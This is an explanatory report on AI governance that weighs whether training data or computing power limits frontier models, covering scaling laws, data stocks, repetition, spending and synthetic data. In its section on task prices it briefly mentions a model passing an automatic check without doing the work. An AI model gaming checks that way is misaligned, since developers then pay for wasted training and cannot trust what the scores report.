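# AI governance if training data, rather than computing power, limits frontier models

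## What compute and data do in training, and why compute is easier to control

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Training them takes data, which provides the examples a model learns from; algorithms, which are the methods of learning; and computing power (compute), which performs the arithmetic. Rules for frontier models have so far relied on compute. The European Union attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips abroad. Both policies make most sense if compute is the scarce input, which developers need and cannot easily get. If suitable training data became scarcer than compute, regulators would have to ask which of these rules still work, and whether rules on data disclosure,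 copyright and privacy could serve some of the same purposes.

### From text to a trained model

A language model begins as a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of general ability. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one token is about 0.8 English words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words.

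Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Analysts measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP per second is the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which would keep more than half a million A100s busy for a week at full speed. The total grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, because in the simplest designs every token passes through every parameter.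 A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between training a larger model on fewer tokens and a smaller one on more.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then refine it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples, such as good answers by human experts. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score higher more likely. The scores may reflect the preferences of people who compare answers, or come from an automatic check, such as tests that run the model's code. Developers call a software task with such a check a reinforcement learning environment.

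Pretraining data is mostly text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, which uses compute, and the developer has to find or build the tasks and a reliable way to score them. The amount of data used after pretraining is also no longer small. According to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), current post-training uses about as much data as the entire pretraining of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

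### Data as an equal partner

Until 2022, developers spent most of their extra compute on bigger models. They were following 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who advised using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

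Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and looked for the mix of size and text that gave the lowest prediction error at each compute budget. They found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. They then used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more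 than seven points higher than Gopher. The earlier work had reached a different answer partly because Kaplan's team estimated the results of short training runs from partway through long ones, where a model does worse than it would at the end of a run of the right length.

The equal proportion has held up reasonably well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other teams that found roughly the same thing, though one of them also found that a model of a given size needs less text if the text is better. Many developers now deliberately train on far more than the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. So the finding is better read as a guide to training with the least compute than as a fixed requirement.

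It still changed how people thought about the supply of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Keeping training text in proportion to model size would require slightly more than doubling it every year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock of text on the searchable web grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

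### What "binding constraint" means, and why data might be one again

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would improve the result most for the money, because the other inputs are relatively plentiful. In a bakery with one oven and a storeroom full of flour, the oven is the binding constraint, since a second oven would let the bakery make twice as much bread and more flour would add nothing. Once the bakery has several ovens, the constraint may shift to flour, even though the storeroom holds as much as before. Similarly, an AI developer's binding constraint depends on whether the next hundred million dollars would improve its model more if spent on chips or on data.

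Real cases are rarely as simple as the bakery, because more of either input usually helps a little. Training also differs from baking in ways that matter for policy. Baking uses up flour, but a developer can train on the same text several times, with shrinking benefit. A model running on chips can also write training data, while an oven can't make flour. Much of the dispute over data limits is about how far model-written data can replace human-written data.

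People who ask whether data will become the binding constraint again are thinking of an earlier scare. In 2022, Hoffmann's team wrote that larger, high-quality datasets would be key to further scaling. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at 10%. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* appeared in June 2024 and forecast that, on current trends, models would be using the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Fortune (2024) covered the forecast as a coming bottleneck for OpenAI, and co-author Tamay Besiroglu compared the situation to a gold rush that exhausts a finite resource.

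In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and other laboratories followed. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. If that is right, a developer could for a time do without much new pretraining text. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but new techniques kept up the overall pace.

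Chips were visibly scarce, and spending on them was enormous. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and warned that growth at the leading laboratories might soon depend on how fast the world can make chips.

Concerns about data have since returned and now extend to reinforcement learning. After interviewing 18 people in and around the business of building reinforcement learning environments, Epoch AI described making tasks and environments as a key bottleneck, since extra compute is largely wasted without varied, high-quality tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a similar shortage of detailed human feedback, expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary text is a concern too, at least in some languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck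 isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of the world's web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Compute is still a possible limit on AI progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI that does AI research. Possible limits on it came up in sixteen conversations, and researchers mentioned compute in eleven of them and data in five. The sample is small and the question covers only one kind of progress, but the result is some evidence that data is a serious candidate for the main limit, though not yet the majority view.

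### What makes compute governable

Regulators chose compute partly because it was scarce and partly because it is unusually easy to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why it is easy to regulate, based on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of chips working together. A cluster of 20,000 recent chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings need permits and power lines, and most of them show up in satellite images. But an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a regulator who finds the building still does not know what its machines are doing.

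Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip has a finite capacity, so one user's computation takes up room that another cannot use at the same time. Compute is quantifiable too, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, and that an outside party such as a cloud company can check the total without learning how the model works. They concede that nobody has yet standardised the method of counting.

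The last property is a concentrated supply chain. At the time of the 2024 analysis, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to find, count or withhold compute therefore has to deal with only a few firms. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties, but rated data "low" on detectability and concentration of supply, and "medium" on excludability and quantifiability.

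### What makes data harder to govern

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes using data to govern AI, as others had used compute, but describes several obstacles. Data is non-rival, so one developer's use of a text doesn't stop another from using it. It is often non-excludable, since producers have little power to stop people from taking what they have put online. Anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, so a single leak may be irreversible. It is also easy to hide, because a dataset fits on hard drives and can be encrypted in transit, whereas a data centre needs land and a power supply. Finally, models can increasingly synthesise data, which lets developers generate it in-house. This weakens the whole approach, which relies on regulators being able to watch data pass from producers to developers.

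They still argue for governing data because it would address what a model is trained on, which compute rules cannot do. A regulator can learn the size of a training run from its FLOP total, but not whether the training data included ten thousand virology papers. They also argue that a shortage of good data would create natural points of control, as the shortage of chips has.

That last argument is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Deleting a public web page does not remove it from anyone's training set, and Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages, may well still hold a copy. The conversation logs of a company whose AI assistant has millions of users are closer to a chip in excludability, because they sit on the company's own servers and a rival can get them only by purchase, partnership or theft. Sastry and colleagues allow for this when they note that data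 can stay private until someone publishes it. A licensed news or photo archive falls in between, since the publisher can refuse to sell a copy but has only contract and copyright law to rely on after selling one.

A company's ability to keep others from using its data, though, does not automatically give the state control over that data. A government can block a shipment of chips because few firms make them and the goods have to cross a border. To control private logs, it would have to compel a company that already has them, and it would know about them largely from that company's own records. The company and its partners could still copy the logs easily. Private logs are easier to regulate than the public web in one respect, because a fairly small number of companies hold the largest collections of conversations with AI systems and a regulator can write to all of them, whereas billions of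 people wrote the public web. Synthetic data is as easy to conceal as other data, but producing it in bulk takes chips, so controls on compute may limit it indirectly.

These differences bear on six groups of measures:

- Compute thresholds impose duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities, on developers whose models pass a set number of training FLOP.
- Restrictions on chips and on the copying of model outputs aim to keep rivals from buying the hardware, or from training their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation.
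- Disclosure rules require developers to publish or report what they trained on.
- Restrictions on dangerous data would keep material such as detailed work on pathogens away from training sets, or from people who might misuse it.
- Copyright gives authors and publishers some power to refuse, or to charge for, the use of their work in training.
- Rules for user, workplace and expert data determine who may record people's conversations, screens and professional work, and who may train on the result.

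## How to tell whether data is the limit

The six groups of measures work differently depending on which input is scarce, and outsiders can't find this out directly because developers of frontier models rarely say how much text they train on. However, researchers have a formula for how much extra text and extra compute each improve a model, and estimates of how much usable text exists. A shortage should also change what developers buy and how they train their models.

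### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised the results of their 400 training runs in one equation:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each seen once. E (1.69) is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict every next token. The term with A (406.4) is the penalty for too small a model, and the term with B (410.7) is the penalty for too little text. These two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the part a developer can lower.

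Because the exponents are small, halving the text penalty takes about 12 times as much text, and halving the size penalty takes about 8 times as many parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the learning step that follows takes about twice as many operations.

Suppose a developer has 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of the world's useful public text, and trains on each token once. The formula gives a best model size of about 1.43 trillion parameters, the point at which shifting a little compute between parameters and text would not lower the loss. The run takes 6 × (1.43 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^14), or about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The size penalty is then 0.030 and the text penalty 0.036, for a reducible loss of 0.066. The table shows what happens if the developer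 gets more compute, with and without more text.

| Compute | Reducible loss, text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Reducible loss, text grows too | Text needed in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.066 | 0.066 | 300 trillion tokens |
| 10 times more | 0.050 | 0.046 | about 1,060 trillion |
| 100 times more | 0.043 | 0.033 | about 3,750 trillion |
| Unlimited | 0.036 | 0 | unlimited |

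With the text fixed, the developer spends all the extra compute on a bigger model. The first tenfold increase still brings about four-fifths of the improvement it would have brought with more text. After a hundredfold increase the share is about 70%, and the loss can never fall below 0.036, the penalty for having only 300 trillion tokens. Unlimited compute on fixed text improves the model about as much as 50 times more compute with text to match. A similar calculation by Villalobos and colleagues put the plateau at the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute. Under this formula, the gains from extra compute shrink gradually, and a developer could keep improving its models for years after the text stopped growing.

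Differences of a few hundredths can matter, even though they are small next to 1.69. Chinchilla scored seven points higher than Gopher on the MMLU exam, though by the same formula its loss was only about 0.057 lower.

The formula is much less reliable for predicting when a squeeze would begin. Hoffmann's team fitted the constants to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and the example needs one about 90 times larger. The published constants also contain errors. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication, traced these to rounding, which matters most for the exponent on text (0.2849 before rounding), and to a fitting program that stopped too early. With the paper's corrected constants, the best use of 300 trillion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP, 15 times as much as in the example. Another of the original team's methods gives a figure in between, 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP for 292 trillion tokens.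 All three figures are far above the 10^26 FLOP or so of today's largest runs. The corrected constants hardly change the shape of the squeeze, since a tenfold increase in compute on fixed text still brings more than four-fifths of the possible gain.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much text a developer could save by making the model bigger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises this question in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he estimates that a person has encountered about 200 million words' worth of tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. One common explanation for the gap is that models are still smaller than brains, and larger models learn more from each token. To test this, suppose a model starts at the best size for its text and its parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the text penalty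 can rise from 0.036 to 0.066 without making the model worse overall. Because the exponent on text is 0.28, the developer can then cut the text by a factor of (0.066/0.036)^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5 using the unrounded losses. Patel rounds this to ten, and the corrected constants give about 7. Building bigger models can therefore stretch a limited supply of text only up to that point, and the last part of the saving would take an impractical amount of compute.

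### How much text exists

The figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from the 2024 version of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes about 4 bytes. Those central values give around 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounted for the uncertainty in each value, gave 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A second method, based on how much internet users write, gave 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach.

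Much of this text is useless for training. From filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. They then multiplied the total by up to 5, because developers can train on the same text more than once. The result was an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The AI researcher Will Depue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that there are "only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text". If that figure comes from the forecast, it includes the adjustment for repeated training, and the amount of distinct text is smaller, perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

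The team forecast that the largest training sets would match the effective stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with 2028 as the middle estimate. The forecast assumed developers would train in the way that uses the least compute. Training smaller models on more text would bring the date forward, to 2027 if developers used 5 times as much text as the least-compute method and to 2025 if they used 100 times as much. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, used about 10 times as much.

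The forecast has already changed once. The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. By 2024, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm. Both findings increased the stock of usable text without any new text being written. Regulators should expect further revisions, but nobody can predict their direction.

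As of late 2026, the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and past growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken them to nearly 60 trillion by now. The published sets are much smaller. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens from open collections. *Motif 3* (2026) gives a figure of about 12.5 trillion for a model with a particular emphasis on Korean, and notes that other common ways of splitting text into tokens would make it more than 15 trillion. Each set is at most about 5% of the estimated stock, but neither model comes from a frontier laboratory. Patel's range for frontier models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At the low end, plenty of the stock would remain, and at the high end, none would. Settling the question would require knowing the training-set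 sizes of a handful of companies.

### What repeated text is worth

When text runs short, the simplest response is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to count repeated text as "effective data", the amount of new text that would have helped as much. For example, if each pass over a token is worth 75% of the one before, five passes are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3 new tokens, and no number of passes can be worth more than 4. In the paper's experiments, up to about four passes through the training set (called epochs) were nearly as good as new text, and later passes added less and less.

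For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on web text, with between 50 million and 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 passes. They found that heavy repetition could make models worse, which the effective-data formula does not allow for. The cause is overfitting, in which the model learns details of its training text that do not help it predict anything else. The simplest version of their formula adds to the Chinchilla equation a penalty proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. Each extra pass therefore adds a larger penalty when the model is bigger or the collection is smaller.

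Researchers compared the original Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, with their own formula, which does not. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula recommends a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one predicted unseen text better and did better on 19 language tasks.

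Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run with runs on entirely new text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes when the run had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it had 300. They also estimated the effect of adding compute when the amount of text is fixed. With 500 million distinct tokens, the best run used a model of 164 million parameters and about five passes. Within the range they covered, any way of spending more compute than that made the predicted loss worse, whereas in the worked example extra compute continues to bring gains, though ever smaller ones.

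These experiments used models of at most a few billion parameters, thousands of times less text than a frontier run uses, and one or two training methods. The method matters a good deal. Lovelace's team found that strong weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero, reduced the penalty by about 70%. Even so, repetition seems likely to stretch a collection only by a single-digit factor, and the 300 trillion figure already includes most of that gain.

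Repetition is also a clue to which kinds of text are scarce. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only about a fifth of the available news text and an eighth of the code. Even in 2022, developers were repeating the sources they valued most and had no shortage of the rest. Today, many passes over general web text would be a much stronger sign of a data limit than many passes over mathematics.

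This clue can mislead in two ways. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small trial run may use a scarce collection only once, while the full-sized run with the same mixture repeats it many times, so small experiments can fail to reveal a shortage. In fine-tuning, repetition may not indicate a shortage. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, with equal compute, repeating the same long worked examples of reasoning several times could work better than adding new ones.

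### Better text in place of more compute

Developers can also choose their text more carefully. An experiment published in 2026 measured how much past progress came from better text collections and how much from better model recipes (the architecture, learning algorithm and training settings). It used one open recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

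They trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipe and collection, with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size in each case. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

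At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in text since 2019 were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvements in recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of text collection and recipe at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A model that added one effect for the text and another for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good collection helped more or less regardless of the recipe. But the 2025 recipe and collection together gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate improvements would give.

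The researchers warn that the balance may be different at the frontier, where runs use about ten million times more compute than the largest run in their experiment. The choice of text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large one may do better with a bigger and more mixed collection. Filtering hard for a large run would leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times. The experiment may also understate the value of recipes, because much of the work on model design has gone into keeping very large runs stable and making use of more chips, which does not help small runs. Most of the collections were different selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and the researchers did not test model-written text or material by paid experts.

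A developer with better text can reach the same ability with less compute, so total FLOP is an uncertain guide to ability. If much of the progress came from picking the best pages out of a fixed archive, it will slow down once selection can barely be improved, even if the archive is far from exhausted. The experiment cannot show how close developers are to that point.

### Spending on data and on compute

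Villalobos and colleagues suggested comparing what laboratories spend on data with what they spend on compute. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute, and the team expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed. Depue puts total spending with data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' own teams. According to Barber and Denain, who did the interviews for Epoch AI on reinforcement learning environments, OpenAI alone was on course to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*,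 2026). At that rate, a $1 billion budget for environments would be about one-eighteenth of a year's compute bill, though some of that bill presumably went on serving customers.

Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimating that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. The two results differ mainly in what they count as compute. Zhu and Kang compared the total revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, including any revenue unrelated to the models they studied, with the cost of the final training runs of a few leading models. They left out experiments, abandoned runs and the construction of data centres, all of which developers have to pay for. The broader measure of compute is more useful for judging what limits frontier developers.

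Zhu and Kang's comparison is more convincing for developers who start from an existing model. They cite SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Its developers spent about $360 on compute, while Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 expert-made examples would have cost about $60,000. For a small team improving someone else's model in one field, data may well be the limit already.

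How fast spending on data is growing may be more informative than how much is spent. The largest public clue comes from Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write and grade training material. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Barber and Denain say OpenAI's research compute was set to roughly double in 2026, so on these figures data spending is not clearly catching up with compute. Depue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year from $7 billion.

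Low spending on data does not prove that data is plentiful. Web text was essential to every large model, yet it cost developers almost nothing. Some kinds of data are not for sale at any price, so a shortage of them would not show up as spending. A rising share of spending on data would be good evidence of a shortage, but a low share is only weak evidence against one.

### The price of expert tasks

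Prices help show whether data is the limit because they give some indication of the cost of getting one more useful item. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a reinforcement learning task at between $200 and $2,000, while a few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack may cost $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access.

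Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, that training on a task also costs about $2,400 in compute. A $200 task therefore makes up less than a tenth of the combined cost of task and compute, and a $2,000 task, at the upper end of what developers already pay, makes up nearly half. A badly made task can waste that compute, for instance if the model finds a way to pass the check without doing the work, so paying more for a good one makes sense.

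These prices do not prove a shortage. Interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its experts, so much of the price is ordinary pay for skilled work. A developer can get more tasks by paying more people and supervisors, but it cannot expand the stock of old web text that way. A shortage would show up as a year-after-year rise in the price of a task of constant quality. No public series tracks that price yet, and the average price rises even without a shortage because tasks are getting longer and harder.

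### Uneven ability

If data were the limit, models should be strong in fields with many good examples and weak in fields with few, whereas if compute were the only limit, a bigger training run should help in most fields at once. Depue says we see the first pattern, with models doing worst where the web has little coverage or where the data is private, expensive or not digitised. He thinks they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as at programming if developers had comparable data for them. He also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to their focus on collecting material in those fields.

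This fits the history of reinforcement learning, which began with mathematics and coding and is now moving into office work. But coding and mathematics also differ from law and medicine in that a computer can check many of the answers. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while two good lawyers may disagree about a contract. If the lack of a reliable check is the limit in law, a better way of grading contracts would help more than another million of them. Companies may also have put more effort into coding because programmers were early and willing customers. The leads in mathematics and cybersecurity could reflect better researchers or more compute in those fields.

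Uneven ability is therefore a useful sign of where data may be the limit, but it needs a further test. Stronger evidence would be a developer buying a large amount of training data in a weak field, changing little else, and seeing a jump there that a larger general model did not produce. Developers probably run such comparisons often, but they have little reason to publish them.

### Has data already become the limit?

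Depue argues that AI is entering a "data-limited regime" after a period in which text was effectively free and unlimited and chips were scarce. Reinforcement learning delayed the shortage, because mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers were also available online, but he thinks developers are running out of hard ones. He expects pretraining and reinforcement learning, with modest improvements and enough data, to automate most valuable knowledge work. In his view, the missing data is a record of how that work gets done, and much of that information is inside companies or in people's heads.

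There is some support for this. In an essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI says that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. In November 2026, a panel convened by Stanford University concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, but also that compute for frontier models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

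Developers, however, are behaving as if they are short of compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing for a stock market listing, and says the company's success depends on access to compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion and predicts that the company will need more. A company that expected its chips to stand idle for lack of data would be unlikely to spend this much. The spending is weaker evidence than its size suggests, though, because the company will use many of the chips to answer customers. It will use others to run reinforcement learning or write synthetic data, so some of the spending may be a way around a shortage of human text.

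AI abilities are also still rising fast. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess that better software, which it defines to include better data, cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 10 each year, with a range from 2 to 50. Such rapid progress is hard to reconcile with a general data wall, but it does not refute Depue, who expects rapid progress to continue wherever someone pays for the data. His claim is about which purchases will matter most.

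The evidence suggests that compute is still the main limit on frontier models overall. Public text does not yet limit a run designed to use as little compute as possible, though it may limit developers who train on far more text than such a run would use. Data is quite plausibly the main limit today in some fields, especially professional work that leaves few public records and is hard to grade automatically. This judgement should change if spending on data grows faster than spending on research compute for several years, if tasks of the same quality keep getting more expensive, or if developers start making ten or more passes over ordinary web text.

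## Which kind of data is scarce, and whether compute can replace it

A developer whose model is weak at law might have too few legal documents, documents of poor quality, or no record of how lawyers do their work. More compute helps with some of these problems much more than others. If a model can write the missing data itself, the developer can use more compute to make up the shortage, and rules based on compute remain largely effective. Otherwise, whoever holds the data has the advantage.

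### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage:

- **Quantity.** The developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality.** The developer needs better examples of skills its data already shows, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage.** The data contains no examples of some skill or body of knowledge. A developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel and no record of how an analyst builds one.

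Filtering web pages improves quality but leaves less text. Repeating text in training increases the effective quantity a little, but neither method adds coverage. Forethought thinks shortages of quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also thinks a lack of coverage could be an obstacle to automating AI research, because public code is abundant but records of how good researchers choose their next experiment are rare.

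### Rewriting existing text

The simplest way to make training data is to have a model rewrite text that people wrote. For example, the developer gives the model a web page, asks it to turn the page into a list of questions and answers, and adds the result to the training set. A sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about where the method came from, followed by a short answer. The new version adds no facts, but seeing the same facts in a different form seems to teach a model more than another pass over the original wording.

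*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rewriting text by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Training on the best collection of ordinary web pages gave an average score of 13.77 points across 12 tests.

| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
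|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing in original text helped every time. Part of the gain probably comes from format, since rewritten text looks more like the test questions. Reading comprehension scores rose sharply, while common sense scores fell below those of models trained on web pages.

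Rewriting can take little compute. Niklaus and colleagues found little further benefit from rewriters larger than about a billion parameters, and they used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reading the original and writing the new version take about 4 operations per token for each parameter of the rewriter, while training takes 6 for each parameter of the new model. Rewriting 300 trillion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the earlier worked example, which was the lowest estimate for training on that much text. If the rewriter were as large as the new model, rewriting would take two-thirds as much compute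 as training. Nobody has shown publicly how large a rewriter a frontier model needs.

Developers already use synthetic data in large training runs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters and a training mixture of 20 trillion tokens. A data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the mixture, and about 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were rewritten web text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a mixture of natural text, altered or corrected versions of existing material, and new tasks and solutions written by models.

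These developers still had plenty of human text. Two experiments tested rewriting when human text runs short. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They used another model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for clarity, faithfulness to the source and producing text from which the current model could still learn. They retrained the rewriter whenever progress stalled. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many new tokens as simple repetition. They conclude that developers have underused human text rather than exhausted it. However, the rewriter started as an existing model that had been trained on far more text, so some of the benefit may have come from that earlier training rather than the small collection.

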